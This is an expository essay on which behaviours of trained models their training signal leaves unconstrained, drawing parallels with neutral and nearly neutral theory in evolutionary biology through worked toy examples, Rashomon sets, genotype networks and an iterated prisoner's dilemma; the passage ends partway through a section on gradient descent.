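# Which behaviours of a trained model are left unconstrained by its training signal

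## What a training signal tests and what it leaves open

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or a likely next word. Small image classifiers have thousands of weights, and large language models can have hundreds of billions. Training sets the weights by repeatedly scoring the model's outputs and changing the weights slightly in whatever direction improves the score.

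That score is the training signal. Often it is a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, so lower is better. It can also be a reward, where higher is better, or come from preference labels, with which people or other models mark the better of two answers. The score depends only on certain properties of the outputs, and only on the inputs used in training. Those inputs and their frequencies make up the training distribution. Two models with equal scores can therefore behave differently on other inputs, or in properties of their outputs that don't affect the score. Evolutionary biologists have long studied the same situation in living things, where some traits make no difference to the outcome of natural selection.

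Developers guard against memorisation with a held-out test. They set aside a random part of the data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a passed test as a contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. The contract does not cover other inputs, which require a stress test that evaluates the model on inputs that differ from the training distribution in a chosen way.

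### Genotype, phenotype, fitness and selection

An organism's genotype is its inherited genetic make-up. Its phenotype is its actual traits and behaviour; *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives body size, migration and aggression as examples. Fitness is, roughly, success in surviving and leaving offspring, and selection is the process by which fitter variants become more common over the generations. Genes affect fitness only through the phenotype, as *Evolving a Field* stresses, so selection cannot act on a mutation that changes nothing about the organism.

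Not every phenotype affects fitness, either. *The Phenotype-Fitness Map in Experimental Evolution of Phages* describes an unusually clear case, a virus that infects bacteria and grows on an unlimited supply of hosts. Biologists think that just three measurable traits completely determine its fitness in that setting. How the virus would fare if hosts ran short does not affect that fitness.

Terms from machine learning match terms from evolutionary biology fairly well. Weights correspond to the genotype, the model's behaviour to the phenotype, the training score to fitness, and the training distribution to the environment. The mechanisms differ, however. Mutations arise independently of whether they help, and selection then sorts a population of variants. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and usually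 updates a single model. Biological results about how fast traits change therefore need a separate argument before they can be applied to training. In both fields, many different genotypes or weight settings give the same tested result.

### Defining unconstrained behaviour

The smallest useful example is a model that receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and returns w1x1 + w2x2. In every training input the two numbers are equal, and the correct answer is x1. (For instance, x1 could represent the shape of a cow and x2 the grass behind it, in a collection where every cow stands on grass.) The output on a training input is then (w1 + w2)x1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, such as 1 and 0, a half and a half, or −3 and 4. A held-out test cannot distinguish these models, because its inputs also have x1 = x2. But on the new input (1, 0), the output is w1, which can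 be any number.

More generally, a perfect model in this example returns x2 + w1(x1 − x2). Different choices of w1 give the same output where the two features are equal, and their outputs differ more as the gap between the features grows.

The general definition needs a little notation. Write L(w) for the loss at weights w, L\* for the lowest loss that this kind of model can reach, and ε for a tolerance. The near-optimal set is

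R(ε) = { w : L(w) ≤ L\* + ε }.

Machine-learning researchers call R(ε) the Rashomon set, a name the statistician Leo Breiman brought into the field in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film. For a behaviour that can be expressed as a number B(w), such as the output on one named input or how often a chatbot refuses a certain kind of request, the spread is the difference between the largest and smallest values of B(w) over R(ε). A behaviour is unconstrained when its spread is wide. In the two-feature example, R(0) is the line w1 + w2 = 1. Every model on this line gives the same output on (1, 1), but the output on (1, 0) can take any value.

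In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) count two models as equals if they match on every performance metric the developer chose. The models may still differ on any other metric, such as fairness, robustness or the explanations they yield.

The size of the near-optimal set is a poor guide to how much its models' predictions differ. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) compares two hypothetical sets of classifiers. In the first, three models give an input probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 of belonging to a certain class. The second set has only two models, but they give probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10, so it leaves the prediction for that input far more open.

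The tolerance also needs a justification. Hsu and Calmon base it on measurement error. A test set of n examples determines the loss only to within an error on the order of 1/√n, so models whose losses differ by less than that are indistinguishable in practice. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the choice of tolerance as dependent on the application. Either way, calling a behaviour "unconstrained" requires specifying the behaviour, the signal, the kind of model and the tolerance. Biologists need to be similarly specific when they call a genetic variant cryptic. *Wild worm embryogenesis harbors ubiquitous polygenic modifier variation* points out that a variant can be hidden in one trait and visible in another, so the term means little unless one names the trait.

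D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. This matters when those models behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest demonstration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this combination, not β and D separately.

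Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 a day. A transmission rate of β = 0.4 with an infectious period of D = 5 days fits perfectly, and so does β = 0.25 with D = 20. The first pair gives a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second gives a peak of about 48%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the same model that had generated their data, so the ambiguity did not come from using the wrong model. Two of their fitted curves had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

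Bad behaviour outside the training distribution can have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. If the ink reflects a doctor's knowledge that the rest of the image lacks, a model must use it to get the best score. Every well-trained model would then share the fault, and fixing it would require different data or a different training signal.

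### Four ways to escape the test

Some changes to a network's parameters leave its output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these changes. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. The common ReLU neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes the total on otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also has no effect. Similarly, in biology, many RNA sequences fold into the same shape. Such changes to a network enlarge R(ε) enormously but add nothing to the spread of any behaviour.

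The changes to worry about are conditionally neutral ones, which leave the output the same on every tested input but alter it on others. In the two-feature example, raising w1 and lowering w2 by the same amount is such a change. Zhao and colleagues call the corresponding transformations data-dependent. In biology, *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* describes gene variants that affect the phenotype in one environment but not in another. Such variants can become common by chance while they have no effect, then alter the phenotype when the environment changes.

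*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) partly answers how much of a real network's freedom is of this dangerous sort, for small networks that classify handwritten digits. Lanzillotta and Hofmann looked for directions in which one layer's weights could move without changing the outputs on 10,000 training images. In two of the three hidden layers, such directions made up 16 to 64% of the dimensions once the network fitted its data well. Much of this freedom came from ReLU neurons that output zero on many images, since an image on which a neuron outputs zero doesn't constrain that neuron's incoming weights.

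Lanzillotta and Hofmann then doubled the set by adding new digits, and between 93.8 and 99.0% of the slack in the hidden layers remained. Most of it also remained when they added photographs of house numbers or replaced the digits with noise. So most of the slack in these networks was harmless on every new input they tried. This is mildly reassuring, but the percentages only count dimensions, and one bad dimension can be enough to cause a problem. The two-feature model has only one direction of slack, and its behaviour on (1, 0) depends entirely on that direction.

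An untested trait can also change because it is tied to a tested one, which biologists call a correlated response. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* reports a case in the roundworm *C. elegans*. A variant of the gene *nath-10* has a normally hidden effect on how cells in the developing vulva take on their roles. It also changes sperm number and egg-laying rate and gives worms a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. Selection for that advantage may well have spread the hidden effect too.

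In the two-feature model, such a tie can completely determine an untested output. If the architecture forces w1 and w2 to be equal, every perfect model has both at one half, so its output on (1, 0) is also one half, even though no training input tests it. An untested behaviour is therefore not necessarily unconstrained, and much of the argument about what training guarantees is about how many untested behaviours have ties of this kind.

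Finally, a test can be too weak or too rare to maintain a trait. In a finite population, chance differences in who reproduces outweigh small differences in fitness. *Q&A: Evolutionary capacitance* puts the threshold for effective selection at s > 1/Ne, where s is the strength of selection on a variant and Ne is the effective population size. If Ne is 10,000, a variant that reduces fitness by less than one part in 10,000 drifts as if it were neutral.

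The tolerance sets a comparable threshold in training. If we add to the two-feature example a small fraction p of inputs equal to (1, 0), with correct answer 1, and use squared error as the loss, every near-optimal model has w1 within √(ε/p) of 1. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.0001. If one input in a hundred is (1, 0), the output on it lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If only one in ten thousand is, the output can lie anywhere from 0 to 2. Ganesh and colleagues note that, similarly, groups of people with few records in the data tend to receive more arbitrary decisions.

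In practice, there is no sharp line between testing something rarely and not testing it at all. *Q&A: Evolutionary capacitance* notes that supposedly hidden genetic variants usually have some slight effect, which is enough for selection to remove the destructive ones while the mild ones build up.

### What the signal leaves open and what the process settles

The definition so far considers only the signal, so R(ε) contains every setting of the weights that scores well, including many that no actual training run would reach. Training also involves an architecture, initial weights, a method of adjusting them and often earlier training on other data. Inductive bias is whatever in these favours one solution over others that score equally. In the two-feature example, gradient descent from zero weights raises both weights equally and stops at one half each. It therefore gives the same output on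 (1, 0) every time, although the signal leaves that output entirely open.

Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) similarly report, in *From genotypes to organisms*, that in evolution the number of genotypes that produce a phenotype often varies by many orders of magnitude from one phenotype to another, so random mutation produces some phenotypes far more readily than others before selection acts.

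The obvious way to look for unconstrained behaviour is to train the same model repeatedly and compare the results. Usually the runs differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In effect, a training recipe defines a probability distribution over weights, and each new seed draws one sample from it. The samples show how much a behaviour varies under that recipe, but not how much it varies over R(ε), because the recipe may never produce most of the models in that set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the full Rashomon set from an "empirical" one, which holds only the near-optimal models that a given procedure reached.

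If two runs score equally well but disagree about an input, the training signal left the behaviour on that input open. Agreement is harder to interpret, because even when a hundred runs agree, either the signal or the recipe they share may have fixed the behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their own reruns a conservative indicator of what the signal leaves open. The more the runs have in common, the more conservative the indicator is. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 50 medical-image classifiers for each combination of dataset and architecture, all from the same pretrained network, with new random starting weights only in the last layer. Ganesh and colleagues raise the same concern about whole industries, since developers who follow the same conventions tend to produce models that behave alike.

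The kind of openness that matters depends on the question. A hospital that plans to retrain its classifier by the same recipe needs to know how much the recipe's results vary. Anyone who infers a good property from a good score is relying on the signal, and has to allow for the whole of R(ε) unless they can say what the rest of the training process contributes. A new optimiser or a different pretrained network can also change that contribution, and may shift a behaviour without changing the score.

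A directed search gets closer to the full set of models with similar loss than repeated training does. Hsu and Calmon start from a trained classifier, pick one input and one class, and adjust the weights to raise that class's probability while keeping the overall loss within tolerance. They then repeat this for the other classes. On four datasets (income, reoffending, school mathematics and small photographs), the search found more disagreement about individual inputs than training 100 models from different initial weights did. The search still starts from an ordinarily trained model, and Hsu and Calmon think its results may also be underestimates.

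## Evolutionary theory of changes that selection does not see

Evolutionary biologists developed their theory of changes unaffected by selection in the 1960s, after new laboratory methods produced two surprising results. Most biologists had expected selection to act strongly on almost every difference between proteins. The first result was that between a quarter and a third of the genes in one species of fruit fly existed in more than one version (Pritchard 2023, *Natural Selection III. Genome-wide extent of selection*). The second was that proteins seemed to change at a steady pace over hundreds of millions of years. One of them, cytochrome c, which helps cells release energy, differs in make-up between species, but experiments found no difference in how well the versions worked.

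In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), the geneticist Motoo Kimura concluded that most replacements of one DNA letter by another in mammals had spread by drift, because they made almost no difference to fitness. From the differences between a few proteins in various animals, he estimated that a line of mammals replaces one letter of its DNA about every two years. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had earlier estimated that selection could replace a gene variant only about once every 300 generations, because each replacement requires carriers of the old variant to die or leave fewer offspring. If selection had driven replacements at Kimura's rate, no mammal species could have sustained the losses.

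### Why population size cancels out

Kimura's argument about the cost of selection depends on rough estimates, but the central result of neutral theory follows from a short calculation. A population of N individuals with two copies of each gene has 2N copies of that gene. If each copy mutates with probability μ per generation, the population produces 2Nμ new mutations per generation.

Most of them soon disappear by chance. Far enough in the future, however, every copy in the population will descend from just one of today's 2N copies. If no copy has an advantage, each is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a new neutral mutation has a probability of 1/2N of spreading to the whole population. Biologists call this fixation. The rate at which neutral mutations become fixed is therefore

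2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ.

For example, suppose a stretch of DNA mutates with probability 0.0001 per generation. A population of 10,000 produces two new mutants per generation, each with one chance in 20,000 of fixation. A population of a million produces 200, each with one chance in two million. In both cases, one mutation becomes fixed every 10,000 generations on average. (The calculation assumes that mutations are rare. If a site mutates so often that new mutants appear before drift has settled the fate of the old ones, population size starts to matter.)

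Larger populations have more neutral variation at any one time, even though they replace neutral variants no faster. If u is the rate of neutral mutation in a gene and N is the population size, a random individual carries two different versions of that gene with probability 4Nu/(4Nu + 1). Kimura calculated that at a mutation rate of 0.000015, this probability is 12% in a population of 2,300 and 35% in one of 9,000.

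If only a fraction λ of mutations is neutral and selection removes the rest, the rate falls to λμ. Biologists can then estimate how strongly selection constrains a protein from how fast the protein changes. Fibrinopeptides, fragments that an enzyme cuts off when blood clots, change about 19 times as fast as cytochrome c. In human genes, mutations that alter a protein have become fixed at about 14% of the rate of silent mutations, which change the DNA but not the protein. Pritchard interprets this to mean that about 14% of protein-altering mutations are effectively neutral. Comparing species in this way resembles comparing repeated training runs, because the parts that differ most are those that selection or training constrains least.

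### When selection is too weak to matter

Few mutations have exactly zero effect on fitness. A formula from Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, covers the others. If each copy of a mutation changes fitness by a small amount s, a single new mutation becomes fixed with probability

U = 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

As s approaches zero, U approaches the neutral value 1/2N. Dividing U by that value gives 4Ns / (1 − e^(−4Ns)), the chance of fixation relative to that of a neutral mutation. This ratio depends only on the product of population size and fitness effect. In a population of 10,000, the ratio takes the following values.

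| Size of the effect on fitness | Chance of fixation if beneficial (neutral = 1) | Chance of fixation if harmful (neutral = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.00005 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001 | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 40 | less than 0.000000000000001 |

In 1973 the geneticist Tomoko Ohta argued that many mutations are slightly harmful, but not harmful enough for selection to remove them reliably. Her nearly neutral theory puts the threshold at about 1/(2Ne), which is 0.00005 for the population in the table. Using 1/Ne instead makes little difference, because selection's influence increases gradually with the size of a mutation's effect. *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* treats a mutation as neutral when 4Ns is far below 1 and as governed by selection once Ns reaches 2, which for this population means an effect of 0.0002.

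Chance matters even well above the threshold. A mutation with an advantage of 0.001 is 40 times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, but its probability of fixation is still only 0.002, so drift eliminates 998 of every 1,000 such mutations.

Selection can act strongly on a mutation in one species and have almost no effect on the same mutation in another. *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* gives effective population sizes of 10,000 to 30,000 for humans and chimpanzees, and 450,000 to 810,000 for house mice. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.00001 becomes fixed about 80% as often as a neutral one in a population of 10,000, but less than a millionth as often in a population of 450,000. The paper suggests that weak selection may explain why the DNA regions that control genes have changed so freely in humans and chimpanzees.

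Chance also matters more when selection varies from one generation to the next. Kimura analysed a variant that is beneficial on average, but whose advantage fluctuates with a variance ten times that average. If the variant starts at a frequency of 1%, its chance of fixation is only about 3%, even in a very large population.

In simulations of a small population of 20,000 individuals, *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* found that beneficial mutations could offset the damage from slightly harmful ones, because the beneficial mutations had larger effects, though they were much fewer. Overall fitness can therefore hold steady or improve while many individual parts get slightly worse.

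### How much of evolution is neutral

According to Pritchard, it is now uncontroversial that most new mutations are neutral and that selection opposes most of the others. Geneticists still argue about the small minority that become fixed. Beneficial mutations can be common in this minority even if they are rare among new mutations. Suppose that 20% of the new mutations in a gene are neutral and 1% have an advantage of 0.001. In a population of 10,000, each beneficial mutation is 40 times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, so two-thirds of the mutations that become fixed are beneficial.

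John McDonald and Martin Kreitman devised a test in 1991 to measure the share of changes that are beneficial. Beneficial mutations spread quickly, so researchers rarely catch one while a species still has both versions. If selection has driven many changes to a protein, then protein-altering mutations should make up a larger share of the fixed differences between species than of the variants within a species. In one fruit fly gene, they counted 7 protein-altering and 17 silent differences between species, compared with 2 protein-altering and 42 silent variants within species.

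Later applications of the test to whole genomes suggest that selection drove as many as half of the protein differences between fruit fly species. The estimate for humans and other primates is between 0 and 10%, and is still disputed. Nearly neutral theory predicts roughly this gap, because fruit flies have much larger populations, in which selection can act on mutations with smaller effects.

Some defenders of neutral theory reject the high estimates of beneficial change. Hughes, in *Near Neutrality*, attributes them to badly conceived statistical methods and argues that slightly harmful mutations explain the data better. In gut bacteria, however, a model without beneficial mutations fits the DNA only if about 90% of protein-altering mutations reduce fitness by roughly 0.003%, which is too little for any experiment to detect. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes*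 argues that beneficial mutations may instead have arisen and later mutated back, which would hide them from the model.

Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers set the cutoff for calling a mutation neutral. *Near Neutral Selectionist Theories (NNST) for SARS-CoV-2* sorted mutations of the virus that causes COVID-19 using two sets of cutoffs. Under Ohta's cutoffs, 1 to 4% of mutations counted as weakly harmful, depending on the part of the genome. Under cutoffs based on the virus's own data, 13 to 63% did. An estimate of how much is neutral therefore means little unless the cutoff is given, just as the size of a trained model's near-optimal set depends on the tolerance chosen.

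Even the strongest version of neutral theory is about molecules and allows for adaptation in the whole organism. Pritchard gives the example of a cicada with almost perfect camouflage, whose colouring is clearly a product of selection even if most of the changes in its DNA are not. A high proportion of neutral mutations therefore doesn't show that an organism's traits are free to vary. Whether they are depends on how the neutral variants are arranged and what lies next to them.

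### Networks of equivalent genotypes

In the 1960s Frank Salisbury asked how evolution could find working proteins at all. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a protein made of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, far more than the number of proteins that have ever existed. If working proteins are scattered thinly among these sequences, random mutation should almost never produce one.

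In *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), the British biologist John Maynard Smith had already compared protein evolution to a game in which the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time. Every step has to be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. In 1970 he used the comparison to answer Salisbury, arguing that evolution needs only a connected path of working proteins, even if nearly all sequences are useless. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues restate his condition for such paths in *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness* (2015). If one mutation can turn a protein into any of n other sequences, more than 1/n of these neighbours should work at least as well as the original in some environment. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, so on average more than one of them should meet this standard.

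Maynard Smith could not test this idea, but by the 1990s researchers could test it by simulating RNA folding on a computer. An RNA molecule is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, and it folds as some of these units pair with others. A program can predict the pairing from the sequence. The sequence serves as the genotype and the folded shape as the phenotype.

There are far more sequences than folded shapes. For chains of 20 letters, Greenbury and colleagues count about 1.1 trillion sequences and 11,218 shapes. In *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* (1994), Schuster, Fontana and colleagues found that the sequences for a common shape form extensive networks, in which single mutations lead from one sequence to the next without changing the shape. Researchers often call these neutral networks, but genotype network is the more general name.

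The networks of common shapes span the space of possible sequences. Two sequences that fold into the same shape can be about as different as two random ones, as Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues (2018) note in *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces*. Two random RNA sequences agree at only about a quarter of their positions, so a molecule can drift until most of its letters have changed without its shape ever changing. Schuster and Fontana add that every common shape occurs within a small distance of any random sequence.

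Such networks would not arise if shapes were assigned to sequences at random. Greenbury and colleagues shuffled the assignments while keeping the number of sequences for each shape. A mutation was many orders of magnitude more likely to preserve the shape in the real assignments than in the shuffled ones. Even so, sequences with the same shape often fall into several separate networks, partly because a series of single mutations cannot swap a paired G and C without breaking the pair along the way.

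In a small example of what a network makes possible, a genotype is a string of three digits, each 0 or 1, so every genotype has three neighbours. The genotypes 000, 001 and 011 all produce phenotype A, and their other neighbours produce phenotypes B to E as follows.

| Genotype | Neighbours that also produce A | New phenotypes one mutation away |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | B, C |
| 001 | 000 and 011 | D |
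| 011 | 001 | B, E |

A population at 000 can reach B or C with one mutation, but not D or E. If it drifts along the network to 011, its phenotype is still A, but E is now one mutation away and C is not. Each genotype on the network has at most two new phenotypes one mutation away, while the network as a whole has four.

The genotype 001 is the most robust of the three, because two of its three possible mutations leave the phenotype unchanged. It also provides the only neutral path between the other two genotypes. A phenotype with many neutral mutations has a larger network, and a population that spreads over it comes within one mutation of more new phenotypes. Robustness can therefore help innovation, even though 001 itself has the fewest new phenotypes next to it.

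The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner developed this argument in several books, including *Robustness and Evolvability in Living Systems*. Similar networks also appear in models of metabolism and of how genes switch one another on and off. In the metabolic models, a genotype is a list of chemical reactions and a phenotype is the set of foods the organism can live on.

Greenbury and colleagues found that neighbouring genotypes on a network tend to mutate to similar phenotypes. This limits the benefit of drift, which uncovers new phenotypes more slowly than it would if neighbours mutated to unrelated ones. Drift also helps little in some models of protein folding. Manrubia and colleagues point out that these models have only small, mostly disconnected networks, so a population can hardly drift.

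Genotype networks also depend on the environment in which biologists define them. If 000 and 011 both produce A at 20 degrees but only 000 does so at 30 degrees, the mutations between them are conditionally neutral. A population kept at 20 degrees can drift from one to the other, and its behaviour there would not reveal the difference. Influenza A is a natural example of hidden change followed by visible change. According to Aguirre and colleagues, its genetic diversity expands before a strain appears that human immune systems no longer recognise.

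### Why populations gather at robust genotypes

Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, studied populations on a network of equally fit genotypes. They showed that a large enough population gathers at the genotypes with more neutral neighbours instead of spreading evenly over the network.

In the three-digit example, suppose that only phenotype A survives. Mutant offspring of a parent at either end of the path (000 or 011) die two times out of three, while those of a parent at 001 die one time out of three. All three genotypes reproduce equally fast, but 001 loses fewer offspring to mutation, so its share of the population grows until mutation from 001 to the two ends balances this advantage.

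The balance follows from a table that has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring genotypes and a 0 for every other pair, which mathematicians call the adjacency matrix:

G = [0 1 0; 1 0 1; 0 1 0].

In the long run, the population's shares settle into proportions that don't change when multiplied by this matrix. For the three-genotype path, the ratio is 1 : √2 : 1, or about 29%, 41% and 29%. The average number of neutral neighbours per individual is √2, or about 1.41, compared with (1 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 1.33, if the population were spread evenly. In general, this long-run average equals the largest eigenvalue of G, which is the factor by which G multiplies the long-run shares. It depends on the shape of the network and not on the exact mutation rate.

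Van Nimwegen and colleagues checked the result on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences with the same folded shape. Each sequence had 54 possible mutations, of which 12.0 on average left the shape unchanged. The theory predicted that in an evolving population this average would be 15.7. Simulated populations of 10,000 molecules converged on that value, whether they started from a sequence with 5 such mutations or one with 24. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) extends the idea to proteins.

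The effect disappears when the population is small. If each offspring mutates with probability μ, the fraction of offspring that survive is only μ/3 higher for a parent at 001 than for a parent at either end. Drift overwhelms this advantage unless it is well above 1/N, where N is the population size. In the RNA simulations, the population reached the full predicted value only when population size times mutation rate was about 500. When the product was below 1, the average stayed near 12.0.

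When mutants are this rare, the whole population shares one genotype at a time and occasionally moves to another at random. In the long run, it visits every genotype equally often. A training run usually updates a single model, so any tendency of training to find robust weights needs a different explanation.

### Phenotypes that many genotypes produce

Genotype networks also differ in size, with a few huge ones and many tiny ones. Manrubia and Cuesta (2017), in *Distribution of genotype network sizes in sequence-to-structure genotype-phenotype maps*, attribute this to how many positions in a sequence matter.

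In their simplest model, a phenotype requires particular letters at some positions and allows any letter at the rest. With four letters and 20 positions, 4^15 sequences, or about a billion, produce a phenotype that fixes 5 positions. Only 4^5, or 1,024, produce one that fixes 15, so ten extra requirements make a phenotype about a million times rarer. Each phenotype with many requirements is rare, but there are many such phenotypes because there are many ways to choose the required letters.

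This inequality biases random mutation towards phenotypes with few requirements, and the random initial weights of neural networks have a similar bias. Biologists disagree about how much the bias in mutation affects the outcome of evolution.

Selection can favour a phenotype only after mutation has produced it. Adaptationists argue that fitness differences outweigh differences in how often mutation produces each variant, because a fitter variant multiplies exponentially relative to its competitors and should win after enough generations, however rarely it arises. This argument assumes that the fitter variant has already appeared and survived its first few generations.

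Kimura's formula shows when each side is right. Suppose mutation produces phenotype F (for frequent) 1,000 times as often as phenotype R (for rare). F is exactly as fit as the current phenotype, while R has an advantage of 0.001. In a population of 10,000, each R mutant is 40 times as likely to become fixed as each F mutant. But F mutants are 1,000 times as common, so F is still 25 times as likely to be the next phenotype to take over. In a population of a million, the advantage of R is worth a factor of 4,000 and R becomes four times as likely as F. (This calculation assumes that mutations are rare enough for each one to become fixed or disappear before the next arrives.)

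Frequency can thus outweigh a real fitness advantage, but a large enough population or fitness difference reverses the result. Manrubia and colleagues describe the wider argument as far from settled, partly because we can observe only the variants that succeeded in nature. When two phenotypes are equally fit, the adaptationist reply does not apply, and the bias can make one far more likely than the other.

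### An untested response in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The same theory applies to behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose members of a population meet at random, play ten rounds with each partner, and leave offspring in proportion to their points.

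Most of the population plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A mutant appears that cooperates unconditionally. The mutant and its tit-for-tat partners cooperate in every round, so everyone scores 30. The two strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, and nobody defects. The mutation is therefore conditionally neutral, and the share of unconditional cooperators drifts.

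That share determines whether a defector can succeed. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Against an unconditional cooperator, the defector gets 50. If unconditional cooperators make up a share q of the population, a rare defector scores on average

14(1 − q) + 50q = 14 + 36q.

This exceeds the residents' 30 points once q is greater than 16/36, or 4/9, so defectors spread above that share and selection removes them below it. The residents cooperate in every round in both cases, so observing them before a defector arrives cannot show which side of the threshold the population is on. A population above the threshold is no longer stable, because it has lost an untested response by drift.

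Drift carries a neutral share to the 4/9 threshold fairly often. The expected change in a neutral share is zero, so a share that starts at p reaches 4/9 before it reaches zero with probability p divided by 4/9. For a single mutant among 100 players, this probability is only about 2%, but new mutants keep appearing.

Once defectors are common, selection again acts on the difference between the two resident strategies. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses only the first round and scores 9 over the ten rounds, while an unconditional cooperator scores 0. The unconditional cooperators therefore decline relative to tit-for-tat. If they die out, the outcome depends on the remaining share of tit-for-tat players. A tit-for-tat player scores 30 with its own kind, and two defectors score 10 each with one another, so tit-for-tat outscores defection as long as its share is above 1/17. Cooperation can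 then recover, this time among players who retaliate against defection. Below 1/17, defection takes over.

An adaptationist could reply that few real populations go without defectors for long, and that even a few defectors are enough to keep retaliation under selection. If a share d of the population defects, tit-for-tat gains about 9d points over unconditional cooperation, on a total of about 30, which is a fitness advantage of roughly 0.3d. In a population of 10,000, this advantage passes 1/N, the threshold at which selection starts to outweigh drift, when d is about 1 in 3,000, or three or four defectors at any one time.

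Accidental defections also expose retaliation to selection, but they can make it a disadvantage. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting until another mistake or the end of the game. While this lasts, they average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they earn when both cooperate. An unconditional cooperator would have kept cooperating after the mistake, so selection can favour the loss of retaliation in a population where mistakes are the only defections.

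## Mathematical theory of what gradient training leaves free

A population of tit-for-tat players can lose its untested response to defection because mutation keeps producing players without it. Plain gradient descent has no equivalent of mutation. It doesn't make weight changes that have no effect on the loss, so the initial weights determine the untested behaviour. The two-feature model shows this exactly.

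### Gradient descent on two weights

The model returns w1x1 + w2x2, and both features, x1 and x2, equal the correct answer in every training input. If the loss is half the squared error, then for an input where the answer is 1 it is ½(w1 + w2 − 1)². The slope of this loss with respect to each weight is w1 + w2 − 1. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from each weight. Both weights therefore always move by the same amount, so w1 − w2 never changes.

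Training that starts at (0.9, −0.3) has to raise the sum by 0.4, so each weight rises by 0.2 and training ends at (1.1, −0.1). Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the first returns 1.1 on the new input (1, 0) and the second returns 0.5. Further training cannot remove this difference, because both slopes are zero once the weights add up to 1.

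Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so also shrinks w1 − w2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step removes about 20% of the training error but only 0.1% of w1 − w2. The error falls to a hundredth of its initial value in about 21 steps, while the difference takes about 4,600. If training stops when the loss levels off, the model's output on (1, 0) still depends on its initial weights. After much longer training, that output is just under one half for any initial weights.

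The even split between the features depends on their units. If the second feature's values are ten times as large (x2 = 10x1), gradient descent from zero moves w2 ten times as far as w1, and the second feature supplies 99% of the output. With Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the steps so that all weights move at similar speeds, the second feature supplies only 91%, though both models have a perfect score.

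### When noise moves the untested part

In practice, training estimates each slope from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, which makes the steps noisy. This noise cannot change w1 − w2, because every training input moves both weights by the same amount, and so every minibatch does too. Errors in the labels cannot change w1 − w2 either, since they affect only the sum w1 + w2.

Noise that affects each weight separately does change the difference w1 − w2. If each step adds an independent random error of about 0.001 to each weight, the difference drifts freely, in the biologists' sense of drift, and after a million steps it is typically 1.4 away from where it began.

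Minibatch noise can also change untested behaviour if the perfect solutions lie on a curve instead of a straight line. Adding one weight to the model makes it a minimal two-layer network,

output = a(v1x1 + v2x2),

which fits the data whenever a(v1 + v2) = 1. Noisy labels keep knocking the weights off this curved set, and the gradient keeps pulling them back. On a straight set, the push and the pull lie along the same line and cancel. On a curved one, their directions differ slightly, which leaves a small movement along the set.

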